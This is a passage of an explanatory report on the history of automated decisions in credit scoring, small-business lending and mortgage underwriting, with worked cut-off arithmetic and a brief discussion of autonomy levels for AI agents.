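# How automated decisions replaced human sign-off in credit, underwriting and advertising, and what the record suggests for AI agents

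## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

In business, automated decision-making means using a computer system to decide individual cases that an employee would otherwise decide, such as whether to grant a loan, insure a driver or run an advertisement. It began in American consumer lending in the late 1950s and later reached mortgages, insurance and online advertising. Companies in the same fields are now giving work to AI agents, which are systems built on a general AI model that plan several steps towards a goal someone gave them and use tools to carry them out.

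In credit, underwriting and advertising, decision authority moved from people to machines. Decision authority is the power to make a decision that takes effect without anyone else's approval. A program that opens accounts without human review has this authority, but a junior loan officer who needs a manager's signature does not, however good the officer's judgement. Human sign-off means that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Under full automation, each decision takes effect without a person looking at it, though people still set the rules.

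### One loan application

Suppose a customer asks to borrow $2,000 from a bank. If the customer repays, the bank makes $200. If not, it recovers a little and loses $1,800.

For most of the history of lending, a loan officer read the application, compared it with the bank's guidelines and said yes or no. *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations* (Fishelson-Holstine, 2004) describes many of these guidelines as hurdles, where strength on one cannot make up for weakness on another. A fixed limit that rejects an application in this way is called a knockout rule. Fishelson-Holstine was a vice president at Fair Isaac, the company that sold the first commercial scoring systems, and writes as an advocate of scoring.

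Now the bank gives the officer a score, a number that ranks cases by predicted outcome. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures deposits and examines banks, explains the method in a manual for its examiners dated March 2007. According to the chapter *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), analysts normally start from at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. They look for characteristics that separate good accounts from bad, such as existing debts or time with the current employer, and give points to each possible answer. A new applicant's score is the sum of these points. The officer reads the score alongside the file and may disregard it, so a human still signs off, but whether that sign-off means much depends on how often the officer disagrees with the score.

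The larger change comes when the bank uses the score to make decisions. It sets a cut-off or, more often, two. The system approves applications above the upper cut-off and declines those below the lower one. Applications in between are referrals, which are now the only ones an officer decides. If our customer's score is good, the customer gets an answer that no employee has seen.

Finally, the bank closes the gap between the two cut-offs. The system then approves or rejects every application, and the officer has no part in individual cases.

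People can also step in after the system has made a recommendation, and a decision that departs from it is called an override. FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), another chapter of the manual, calls it a low-side override when the bank lends to someone below the cut-off and a high-side override when it turns away someone above it. The reason may be a fact that the score left out, a special rule from management, or the officer's intuition. Overrides are easy to confuse with referrals, since the same employee often handles both, but in a referral the system leaves the decision to the person, so there is no recommendation to override.

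Bank supervisors discourage frequent overrides of credit scores. The FDIC manual equates a high volume of overrides with having no cut-off, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, warned in a bulletin announced by OCC (1997) that excessive overrides can undermine a scoring model. The evidence that officers who override do worse than the score is weaker than these warnings suggest. Rona-Tas, in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*, cites studies in which low-side overrides (approvals of applicants who scored below the cut-off) tended to be mistakes, but notes that the studies compare those borrowers with the average borrower. The fair comparison is with people who scored just above the cut-off. The studies also ignore high-side overrides, in which officers reject applicants who scored above it.

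### What leaves with the officer

The officer at the old-fashioned bank did at least two jobs: judging whether the facts justified a loan, and verifying that the facts were true. A score replaces only the judgement, and according to the FDIC manual it is only as good as the data that go in. An applicant who invents an employer gets the same points as someone who has one. So a bank that automates the judgement still has to decide who, or what, will check the application, and it may decide to check less. Fishelson-Holstine lists this among the benefits of scoring in mortgage lending, where lenders could accept a tax form instead of verifying income, or look at a house from the street instead of getting a full appraisal, for applicants with better scores. Checking less may be sensible when the score is a good guide and the borrower is honest, but it is a separate choice from automating the approval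 and has separate risks, even though the phrase "removing the human" covers both.

The other distinction is between case-level decisions, which settle one application or one ad, and policy-level decisions, which set the rules, cut-offs and budgets for all of them. Full automation removes people from the case level. The bank, not the model, still chooses the cut-off, as Rona-Tas notes, and the FDIC expects managers to set it according to how much risk the bank wants. A manager who sets the cut-off wrong repeats the mistake on every applicant near it until somebody notices, while an officer who misjudges an applicant gets one loan decision wrong.

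Lending policy can also drift toward more risk while the cut-off score stays the same. The FDIC manual gives the example of a bank that raises credit limits, or mails more of its offers to people in lower score bands. Each approval still follows the rules, but the portfolio becomes riskier.

Some lenders also worried about losing authority over lending policy. In 1974 an industry representative told Congress that formal criteria would make lending look "mandated rather than voluntary", because a bank that had published a numerical rule would find it hard to refuse a customer who met it. Rona-Tas, who quotes the testimony, thinks giving up this choice ended up helping the banks, because they could point to the model when accused of discrimination.

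### Where to put the cut-off

The arithmetic of a cut-off is short. Let p be the probability that the applicant defaults, g the gain on a good loan and b the loss on a bad one. The lender gains g with probability 1 − p and loses b with probability p, so the expected profit from approving is

(1 − p) × g − p × b

Turning the applicant down earns nothing. Approval therefore pays when the expression is above zero, that is, when g is greater than p × (g + b), which rearranges to

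p < g / (g + b)

With g = $200 and b = $1,800 the break-even point is 200 / 2,000, or 10%. Here is what happens to a hundred such loans at different default rates:

| Default rate | Gain on repaid loans | Loss on defaults | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $19,000 | $9,000 | +$10,000 |
| 10% | $18,000 | $18,000 | $0 |
| 15% | $17,000 | $27,000 | −$10,000 |
| 25% | $15,000 | $45,000 | −$30,000 |

Lieli and White, in *The Construction of Empirical Credit Scoring Rules Based on Maximization Principles*, derive the same rule in terms of repayment. The lender should approve a loan when the probability of repayment exceeds 1 / (1 + g/b), which is 90% here. A rejection counts as zero because they measure profit relative to putting the money in a government bond.

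Nearly nine in ten of the applicants who fall just short of this cut-off would have repaid. The bank refuses them because one default wipes out the profit on nine good loans. The break-even default rate also depends on the terms of the loan. If the bank could earn $400 on the same customer, it could accept a default rate of about 18%. Lieli and White conclude that a single cut-off for all loans is not optimal. On the records of 1,000 customers of a German bank, their method produced more profitable decisions than a standard statistical model. Because b is the loss to whoever is deciding, a lender that sells the loan on and keeps only $200 of the possible loss breaks even at a default rate of 50%, though the loan is no safer.

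Lenders often state cut-offs as odds. Fishelson-Holstine gives the example of a lender that accepts applicants whose odds of repayment are at least 20 to 1, which is a default rate of just under 5% at the cut-off. If the lender aims to break even on the riskiest applicants it accepts, this cut-off implies that a bad loan costs it twenty times what a good one earns.

All of this assumes that the lender knows p, but most scores only rank people. To turn a score into a probability, the lender has to calibrate it by comparing predicted with actual defaults. In an example from the FDIC manual, a credit bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20 at a certain score, but the bank is seeing five in 20. The cut-off could then be badly wrong even if the score ranked people correctly. With the figures above, the bank would expect to make $100 a loan but would lose $300.

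Referrals cluster around the cut-off because a review is worth the most there. Suppose, using the same numbers, that a reviewer could always tell a good borrower from a bad one. No real reviewer can, so this gives an upper limit on the value of a review. For an applicant with a 1% chance of default, automatic approval is worth $180 on average and a perfect review would raise that to $198, a gain of $18. For an applicant exactly at the cut-off, with a 10% chance of default, automatic approval is worth nothing on average and a perfect review would raise that to $180. If the reviewer's time costs $20 a file, a review is worthwhile for the second applicant but not the first.

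### Degrees of automation

Long before AI agents, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a ten-step scale from full human control to full computer control in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles. In the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. One step higher, the person has a limited time to veto it, and at the top the computer acts and ignores the person. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never intended the scale as a guide to design.

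A single number per system is too coarse a measure of automation, because a system's functions can be automated to different degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, treat four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A bank can automate the decision and leave people to gather the documents, or the reverse. Shneiderman (2020) objects that the scale treats automation and human control as opposites, when a good design could have plenty of both. Lending partly supports this. A bank with full automation and a closely watched cut-off firmly controls its portfolio, but nobody there will catch the one applicant whose file is misleading.

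The scale in current use for AI agents comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). It has five levels, each defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets them beside an older scale by Morris and colleagues. Both scales include a "consultant", but on the older one this is the AI, with the person leading, while on the newer one it is the person, with the agent leading.

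Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from the agent's capability. They also worry that approvers will stop reading what they approve. If one careless click is enough to let the agent act, they argue, an agent that needs approval may be about as risky as one that does not. A loan officer who has to sign a hundred files in a morning poses the same problem.

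### How much has moved

Measuring the scope of automation takes more than one figure. The most common is the share of cases decided with no human, but it leaves out the size of the sums. A lender that automates 90 of every 100 applications, at $2,000 each, and sends the other ten, at $50,000 each, to its staff has automated 90% of its decisions but only about a quarter of the money requested. It also matters whether the automatic decisions include approvals or only rejections, since a lender's losses come from approvals.

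A third measure is the range of cases the system handles, which might be only repeat customers with long credit histories or anyone who applies. The last is how much freedom the system has. A program that answers yes or no to a loan at a fixed price has little. The adaptive control systems in the FDIC manual have more, since they choose among several treatments for each existing credit card account and let the bank test a rival strategy on some of the accounts. Feng and colleagues give the related example of an agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator, so it has a lot of autonomy but very little power to act.

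A reversal is a change that returns some authority to people, narrows what the system may decide, or shuts it down. Examples include referring a wider band of applications to staff and taking a type of loan out of automatic approval. Raising the cut-off for approval is not a reversal, even if it halves the number of loans, because the system still decides every case. Replacing a bad model with a better one is not a reversal either.

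The report begins with credit: scoring from 1958 onward, mortgage underwriting, the subprime boom, online lending, experiments that compared loan officers with automated decisions, and laws that limit full automation. It then covers insurance, ad buying and Facebook's approval of ads, and ends with the AI agents now entering these businesses.

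## Credit scoring in consumer and small-business lending, 1958 to the 2000s

Before lenders had scores, credit managers at banks and department stores decided who could borrow. According to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022), part of the job was judging character, such as whether an applicant seemed organized, mature and responsible. A manager could reject someone because of race, sex, marital status or suspected alcoholism.

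By the 1950s, a few firms had replaced some of this judgement with arithmetic. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) draws on industry interviews to describe the system at Spiegel, a mail-order company in Chicago. Henry Wells designed it, and teams of women ran it with boxes of punch cards and 42-pound mechanical calculators. Spiegel built the system for its own use, and scoring became common because another company spent decades selling it.

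### Fair, Isaac and the scorecard

Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac & Company, now called FICO, in California in 1956. Both came from operations research, which applies mathematics to practical decisions. They wrote to fifty of the country's largest consumer lenders to explain credit scoring, and only American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis, replied. In 1958 Fair, Isaac gave American Investment two scorecards, one for the St. Louis area and one for the rest of the state. By 1960 Fair, Isaac had a system for the client's 800 operations nationwide.

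Most other lenders resisted scoring. Banks trusted their loan officers, and according to Rona-Tas, most bankers found the mathematics hard to follow. Scorecards were also expensive, at roughly $32,000 each. A Fair, Isaac analyst had to travel to a lender's offices and photograph paper files page by page, and women working at home then coded the handwriting for a few cents a file. The evidence for scoring was also thin. Chandler and Coffman's 1979 article is often cited for the superiority of scores, but they admitted that nobody had reported a study comparing scoring with human judgment, and most of the data came from Fair, Isaac. The first large adopters, in the 1960s, were retail chains such as Macy's and Bloomingdale's, which had just put their customer records on computers.

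Early scorecards were printed on cardboard. Clerks totalled the points by hand, so the scoring had to rely on addition alone. The invented card below has three questions and assumes a lender with ten good accounts for every bad one.

| Question | Answer | Share of good accounts | Share of bad accounts | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Owns | 60% | 30% | 36 |
| | Rents | 40% | 70% | 0 |
| Present job | Five years or more | 50% | 25% | 32 |
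| | Less than five years | 50% | 75% | 0 |
| Bank account | Yes | 80% | 40% | 52 |
| | No | 20% | 60% | 0 |

Homeowners make up 60% of the good accounts and 30% of the bad ones, so owning a home doubles the odds of repayment, from 10:1 to 20:1. Renting multiplies the odds by 40/70, or 0.57. The multipliers for several answers are multiplied together, and taking logarithms lets the card add points instead. On this card, every 20 points represents a doubling of the odds. An owner's odds are 3.5 times a renter's, and 20 × log₂(3.5) is 36, so the owner gets 36 points and the renter gets none.

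An applicant who gives the weaker answer to every question scores 0 and has odds of repaying of about 1.3 to 1. A bank that breaks even at a default rate of 10% needs odds of 9 to 1, which on this card is a cut-off of 57. A homeowner with a steady job and no bank account scores 68 and gets the loan, although a knockout rule requiring a bank account would have refused it. A renter with a new job and a bank account scores 52 and is refused, unless the lender permits overrides and a manager makes one. The sums are exact only if the three answers are unrelated among good borrowers and among bad ones. Homeowners probably also tend to stay in their jobs, so adding their points counts some of the same evidence twice. Analysts avoid this by fitting all the weights together.

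The clerk who adds up the points makes no judgement about the applicant. According to Poon, managers setting the cut-off choose between lending the same amount with fewer defaults and lending more at the old default rate. The lender's past choices also shape the scorecard, because the files used to build it contain only people its staff had accepted.

### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. The Federal Reserve Board wrote Regulation B to carry out the Act. The regulation recognizes a credit scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" and calls every other way of evaluating applicants a judgmental system, even if it uses points. To qualify as sound, a scoring system has to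 meet four conditions:

- Its data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
- Its purpose is to evaluate applicants' creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests.
- Its developers built and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as needed to keep it predictive.

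A lender may buy a system from someone else, but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. The regulation lets qualifying systems use an applicant's age as a predictor, provided they do not count it against anyone aged 62 or over. A loan officer using judgement may consider age only where it bears on a specific element of creditworthiness.

Credit scoring gave banks a defence against charges of discrimination, but overrides by loan officers weakened it. In the San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), Paul Smith, a lawyer for the American Bankers Association, describes the Justice Department's 1999 settlement with Deposit Guaranty Bank, which used credit scores but let its officers override them freely. Smith attributes the fair-lending violations to the overrides, not the model. Anti-discrimination law thus led the successor bank to limit its staff's authority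 to override scores and to review the overrides that remained.

Calvin Bradford, a fair-lending consultant, objects in the same publication that a formula can treat applicants equally and still exclude far more minority applicants. In his deliberately extreme example, a cut-off rejects every minority applicant but only some white ones, although nine in ten of those it rejects would have repaid. Regulation B defined what counted as a sound system but did not settle how unequal the results could be. *What Lenders See*, Poon's dissertation, describes Fair, Isaac's disputes with regulators over the definition of discrimination.

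Rona-Tas dates the rapid spread of scoring from 1974, which is consistent with the law having driven it. But demand for credit was also surging, and credit bureaus, which collect borrowers' payment histories, were moving their files onto computers, so it would be hard to separate the law's effect from the effects of these changes.

### Credit cards

Credit card loans were small, so a long and expensive check of each applicant could use up the profit. Rona-Tas blames this cost for the cards' modest growth in the 1960s and early 1970s. Josh Lauer, a historian of credit, told Marketplace that it took too long for a person to vet each application.

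A custom scorecard still needed an application. Around 1980 Fair, Isaac began to sell PreScore, a scorecard that used only credit bureau data. Banks were already mailing millions of card offers, but they chose the recipients with long lists of knockout rules, which removed many good prospects along with the bad. With PreScore, a bank could rank everyone on a list and mail an offer to anyone above its cut-off, including people who had never dealt with it. Banks now made these decisions before customers applied, and without anyone looking at their files.

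PreScore was also a custom product at first, and the bureaus' files differed too much for one version to work with all of them. Fair, Isaac had long held that a good scorecard had to fit a single lender, but at clients' request it agreed to build a generic version for each bureau. Small and new lenders could now use scores without loan records of their own.

The general FICO score followed in 1989, and by 1991 all three remaining national bureaus were selling a version of it. Fair, Isaac built a separate model for each bureau but scaled the results so that the same number meant the same risk at all three, which let lenders switch bureaus without changing their cut-offs. The bureaus were reluctant, and when one of them, TRW, tried to back out of the contract, lenders threatened to take their business elsewhere. Lenders later used the scores to adjust credit limits, set interest rates and,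 from 1995, assess mortgages.

More than thirty years passed between the first commercial scorecard and a score that any lender could buy for almost any borrower. Neither Poon nor Rona-Tas reports what share of card applications banks decided without human involvement.

### American Express's Authorizer's Assistant

American Express also automated decisions about whether to allow a cardholder's purchase. By the late 1980s its computers already approved most purchases without human involvement. They referred the rest to employees called authorizers, for example when a cardholder had not paid earlier charges or when the size or frequency of purchases suggested fraud. The Authorizer's Assistant, which went into production in late 1988, was an expert system, a program of if-then rules that programmers wrote from interviews with experienced staff.

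*Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kingston, 1989) describes a program that, at its launch, advised human authorizers on card transactions. It pulled up the cardholder's history, suggested polite questions for the authorizer to ask by telephone, and recommended approval or refusal, with reasons. In validation tests it authorized 96.5% of transactions correctly, against an average of 85% for the human authorizers. Kingston does not explain how the testers established the correct answer. If they took it from the company's best authorizers, whose knowledge the rules encoded, the test would have favoured the program. He notes that the program could not make allowances for a cardholder whose wife had just had a premature baby.

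A few years later, the program was also resolving some referred purchases automatically and sending the others to an authorizer with its advice, according to American Express's own account, *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992). The same paper introduces a sister system for reviewing risky accounts. If the number of cases was unexpectedly high, managers could use that system's control panel to give it more authority to resolve cases without human intervention. The amount of human review could therefore depend on the office's workload as well as on how risky the cases were.

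*AI at AmEx*, a trade column in Dr. Dobb's from about 1992, credits the system with doing the work of 700 authorizers and saving tens of millions of dollars, but gives no source for either figure. Hernandez (2001), in *American Express Authorizer's Assistant*, quotes the director in charge as saying that the system had run around the clock since 1988 with its original rules still in use.

### What one car lender gained

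Most lenders adopted scoring without publishing the results. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) uses the records of a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or bad credit histories. Interest rates averaged close to 30%, and about 35% of the loans defaulted within a year. Until June 2001, dealership employees questioned each applicant, the company did not look at credit bureau records, and every buyer had to put down at least $600. Then the company began to score every applicant with its own formula.

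The score determined which cars an applicant could finance and set the minimum down payment, which rose to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest applicants. Authority over terms moved from the dealership to headquarters.

Einav and colleagues compared loans from 2000 with loans from July 2001 to June 2002, leaving out the months in between, when the company was trying a simple income rule. To compare similar applicants, they assigned the earlier ones to the risk groups that scoring would have put them in. Profit rose by about $1,000 a loan, on an average loan of about $9,000.

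Roughly half of the gain came from high-risk applicants and half from low-risk ones. High-risk applicants faced higher down payments, so fewer of them bought a car, and those who did defaulted less, which added about $1,200 a loan. Because applicants in this market have very little cash, many of the riskiest left without a formal refusal. The same economists had estimated that each extra $100 of required down payment cuts the chance of a purchase by two to three percentage points. Low-risk applicants' default rate hardly changed, but the company now lent them more, for better cars, at the same high interest rates.

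The study has no comparison group of lenders that did not adopt scoring, and the economy slowed between the two periods. Controlling for local unemployment and house prices made little difference, and the authors found gains at every dealership. The effect of scoring on local managers is less certain. Profits at good and bad dealerships did not converge in the 2009 draft but did in the published article, *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending*. The authors suggest that scores may have substituted for differences in what dealerships knew about their customers.

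### Small-business loans

Banks long thought small-business loans were too varied to score. Analysts then found that the owner's personal credit history predicted repayment well, so lenders could treat a $25,000 business loan much like a credit card. Fair, Isaac released its first small-business model in 1995, using more than 5,000 applications from 17 large banks.

Wells Fargo had started earlier with its own model. In 1992 it began offering pre-approved credit lines of up to $25,000 in California, and in 1995 it extended the programme to all fifty states, with loans of $5,000 to $100,000 by mail. The one-page application asked for the owner's household income and the firm's annual sales. According to American Banker's *Wells' Small-Business Lending via Mail Pays Off*, the bank rose from 11th to second among small-business lenders, with $3.5 billion in outstanding loans, about a year after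 the national launch.

The programme was meant to cut costs. Terri Dial, who ran it, described it in the San Francisco Fed's *The Business of Small Business Lending* (1996) as "a relentless pursuit of cost reduction and expense control". Her department had to pay the branches to process loan applications, and the price was high enough that she looked for customers by mail and telephone instead. She told *American Banker* that banks using face-to-face bankers for $30,000 loans were "kidding themselves" about making a profit. Wells Fargo charged 0.75 to 8.75 percentage points over the prime rate, the rate banks offer their best customers, to cover the cost of small loans and the risk of bad ones.

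Other banks differed in how much authority they gave the score. *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit* (Berger, Frame and Miller, 2002) used these differences to compare them. It matched a January 1998 telephone survey of large US banks, which 99 answered, with Federal Reserve data on loans from 1995 to 1997. The matched data covered about 50 banks a year. About 53% of the banks that scored loans under $100,000 used the score to approve or reject applicants automatically. Only one bank did so for loans of $100,000 to $250,000.

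Banks that adopted scoring held about 37% more of their assets in loans under $100,000 than similar banks that had not, though the result is only weakly significant. They charged interest rates about a third of a percentage point higher and made riskier loans. Berger and colleagues infer that these banks were lending to borrowers they would otherwise have refused.

They then separated "rules" banks, which bought scores from a vendor and let them decide both approval and terms, from "discretion" banks, which built their own models and used the score as one input among others. These are the estimated effects after three years of scoring:

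| | Rules banks | Discretion banks |
|---|---|---|
| Loans under $100,000 as a share of assets (average 1.38%) | up 1.47 points | smaller rise, not statistically significant |
| Interest rate above Treasury securities | up 0.37 points | up 1.99 points |
| Risk rating of new loans | riskier | less risky |

So the growth and the extra risk occurred at banks that automated their decisions, while banks whose officers made the final decision made safer loans and charged more for them. The extra cost of using scores alongside the older methods may explain the higher price, though two percentage points is a lot to add to the rate on a safer loan.

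The comparison is imperfect because banks chose their own approach, and a bank that wanted to grow quickly may have preferred automatic approval for that reason. The two categories also combine separate choices, since a bank could build its own model and still use it to automate decisions. Using scores to set terms had the clearest effect on loan volume, while the effect of automatic approval alone was not statistically significant. The study measured risk by the bank's own rating of each loan, so it does not establish that automatically approved loans defaulted more often.

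Automatic approval spread quickly in small-business lending. *Small Biz Scoring to Face First Test*, an American Banker article from about 2001, reports that some major lenders had automatically approved up to two-thirds of business loans under $100,000 the year before.

### Few reversals

Berger and colleagues observe that banks that adopted small-business scoring tended to keep it. When the economy slowed around 2001, a number of banks raised their cut-offs and fewer applicants passed, but the banks still decided by score. A year earlier, Michael James, a Wells Fargo executive, had warned that some banks relied on scoring too heavily and that nobody had yet used it through a downturn. The proposed remedy was to monitor existing loans more closely.

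There is one sign of a real reversal, in car finance. In May 2008, during the credit crisis, the trade publication Ward's Auto ran a report headlined "Lenders deactivate automated decision-making". *Rise of the Machines*, a later study of automated underwriting, lists the report among its references. The headline does not show how many lenders did this or whether they later switched the systems back on.

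Not all car lenders fully automated their underwriting. *When Models Fail* (2025) documents large differences in the use of automated underwriting between lenders, and even within the same company. When the COVID-19 pandemic made applicants' data less reliable, default rates on automatically underwritten car loans rose substantially.

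## Automated mortgage underwriting at Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae

Card companies and small-business lenders automated decisions about their own loans, but the most widely adopted systems in the US mortgage market came from two companies that do not lend to home buyers. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs), buy mortgages from lenders. The sale gives the lender money to lend again and transfers most of the default risk to the GSE, so lenders have a strong reason to make loans that the GSEs will buy. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, note that even lenders who planned to keep their loans used the GSEs' guidelines as a benchmark. In 1995 both companies released software that could assess a loan application in minutes.

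### Underwriting by hand

Until the 1990s, an underwriter checked each mortgage application against a set of knockout rules. One limited the loan-to-value ratio, the size of the loan compared with the value of the house. Others limited the debt-to-income ratio, the share of the borrower's monthly income spent on debt payments. The usual limits were 28% for housing costs alone and 36% for housing costs plus car loans and other regular debts.

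A household that earns $4,000 a month and pays $400 a month on a car and credit cards can spend up to $1,120 on housing under the 28% limit. The 36% limit allows $1,440 for housing and debt payments combined, which leaves $1,040 for housing. If the house it wants would cost $1,100 a month, the application fails, even if the household is putting down half the price in cash.

In practice, underwriters made exceptions. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, explain that decisions were easy when an application met every requirement. In marginal cases, the underwriter had to judge whether, for example, a large down payment made up for a high debt ratio. Underwriters learned to do this from experience and from older colleagues.

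### Copying the underwriter

In 1991 Countrywide, one of the largest US mortgage lenders, began building the Countrywide Loan Underwriting Expert System (CLUES), software meant to reproduce underwriters' judgement. The company had run short of qualified underwriters during a refinancing boom, when many homeowners replaced their mortgages to get lower interest rates. According to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, the developers based the system's rules on the decisions of expert underwriters, and the main aim was to process more loans per employee without changing lending standards.

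CLUES went into operation in February 1993. It used selected information from the application, credit report and appraisal to either approve the loan or send the file to a human underwriter, who alone could reject it. Countrywide funded approved loans with no further review. *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) reports that the system handled more than 8,500 loans a month in over 300 branches.

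Fannie Mae began in much the same way. Its system, Desktop Underwriter, went into production in June 1995. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that the early versions mostly automated the company's existing manual guidelines. Fannie Mae added statistical methods gradually. In *Desktop Underwriter*, McDonald, Pepe and colleagues (1997) describe a mixture of rules of thumb and statistics that could work with incomplete, unverified and conflicting data.

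Foote and colleagues call copying human underwriters a dead end. Mortgage defaults are rare, so underwriters had little chance to learn from them. Suppose an underwriter approves 500 loans a year and 1% of them eventually default. Those five bad loans each have a different mix of income, savings and credit history, and most default long after the underwriter has moved on to other files. Five such cases are too few to work out how much extra down payment makes up for a given amount of extra debt. A program that copies underwriters also copies their guesses. If its developers measure success by how often it agrees with the underwriters, they will count its correct decisions as errors whenever the underwriters were wrong.

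An industry professional quoted by Foote and colleagues wrote in 1998 that these systems had brought speed and consistency, but that by 1995 people seriously doubted their accuracy. Copying human underwriters worked well enough for Countrywide, which wanted each employee to process more loans. Its system, CLUES, was evaluating 600 loans a day by 1996, according to *Artificial intelligence at Countrywide* (Stobie and Winner, 1996). Countrywide was still using CLUES in 2003, when its software supplier MindBox (2003) announced that the system was available to every branch and call-centre agent.

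### Predicting default

Freddie Mac studied the outcomes of past loans rather than how underwriters made decisions. Its analysts used the loan records to estimate how much each characteristic of the borrower and the loan changed the chance of default, with the others held constant.

At first many lenders doubted that credit scores would help, because mortgages, unlike credit card balances, are secured by a house. Economists' standard theory of mortgage default also left out the borrower's payment history. In the theory, borrowers stopped paying when the house was worth sufficiently less than the loan, and those who lost their jobs borrowed elsewhere to keep up. Freddie Mac's data did not fit the theory. Borrowers with FICO scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those with scores above 660.

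The debt-to-income ratio, which had disqualified so many applicants, turned out to predict default only weakly. Foote and colleagues explain this with a "double-trigger" account, in which most defaults happen when borrowers lose income and also owe more than the house is worth. Someone who loses a job cannot make the payments whether they took up 25% or 45% of the old salary, but can avoid default by selling if the house is worth enough to pay off the loan. The evidence that the ratio predicts default only weakly is limited, however, because underwriters had mostly kept debt ratios below the limits and made exceptions for borrowers with other strengths. Past loans would therefore show less about how a high ratio affects an ordinary borrower.

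Freddie Mac first used credit scores to guide how closely people reviewed each loan. In July 1995 it wrote to its lenders recommending a basic review for borrowers with FICO scores above 660, a more comprehensive one for scores between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed review for scores below 620. A score of 720 or more could help justify a debt ratio above the guideline. Within months Fannie Mae recommended the same cut-offs.

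In American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, Freddie Mac executive Ann Schnare argued for going beyond the old guidelines. She said they had "some real truth in them" but did not allow trade-offs and could not show when several modest risks together made an otherwise sound application too risky.

### Three loans on the Gold Measure Worksheet

The Gold Measure Worksheet was a one-page mortgage scorecard that Freddie Mac designed for Affordable Gold, a programme for lower-income buyers. It counted risk in units, and an application met Freddie Mac's standard if it had 15 or fewer. Foote and colleagues use the worksheet to score three invented loans. Reserves are the borrower's savings, measured in months of payments.

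| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value ratio | 90%: 0 | 90%: 0 | 99.5%: +13 |
| FICO score | over 790: −16 | 640: +17 | over 790: −16 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | over 50.5%: +30 | below 32.6%: 0 | 50.5%: +18 |
| Reserves | 2–3 months: 0 | 2–3 months: 0 | 5 months: −6 |
| Interest rate | fixed: 0 | fixed: 0 | adjustable: +6 |
| Total risk units | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| Result | passes | fails | just passes |

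The knockout rules would have rejected Loans A and C for their debt ratios, since even Affordable Gold, which had looser limits than usual, normally capped the ratio at 38%. Only Loan B fails, although its ratio is well within every limit, because nothing in the application makes up for the borrower's credit score. Loan C has almost no down payment, a heavy debt load and an interest rate that could rise, but it passes because the borrower has an excellent credit record and five months of savings. With only two or three months of savings, it would have scored 21 and failed.

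Foote and colleagues conclude that the worksheet gave little weight to the debt ratio. But in these examples, moving from the lowest debt ratio to the highest adds a penalty of 30 units, nearly as much as the 33 units between a FICO score of 640 and one above 790. The bigger change from the old rules was that a borrower could make up for a high ratio.

Borrowers benefited from this trade-off. In 1996 two writers describing Freddie Mac's system gave the example of Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted a $105,500 house. She was approved in three days, although the payments would take nearly 45% of her income. Another report that year described approvals at debt ratios as high as 72%.

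### The test on 1,000 loans

Freddie Mac compared its models with human underwriters on about 1,000 Affordable Gold loans it had bought from one large lender. The lender had underwritten the loans by hand and made them in 1993 and 1994. Freddie Mac's quality-control staff then found that the loans fell outside the company's guidelines. Analysts scored 700 of them on the Gold Measure Worksheet in a few hours, and about half passed. Human underwriters took six months to review all 1,000 files and also passed about half, but the loans they passed differed substantially from those that passed on the worksheet.

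Freddie Mac tracked all the loans. Over the first three years, loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that passed. The underwriters' ratings predicted almost nothing.

Freddie Mac's researchers later ran the same loans through reconstructed versions of Loan Prospector, the automated underwriting system the company released in 1995. The table shows how often each group fell 90 days behind on payments relative to the whole pool, where 1.00 is average.

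| Who decided | Share accepted | Delinquency of accepted loans | Delinquency of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | 0.21 | 1.63 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87.3% | 0.70 | 3.08 |

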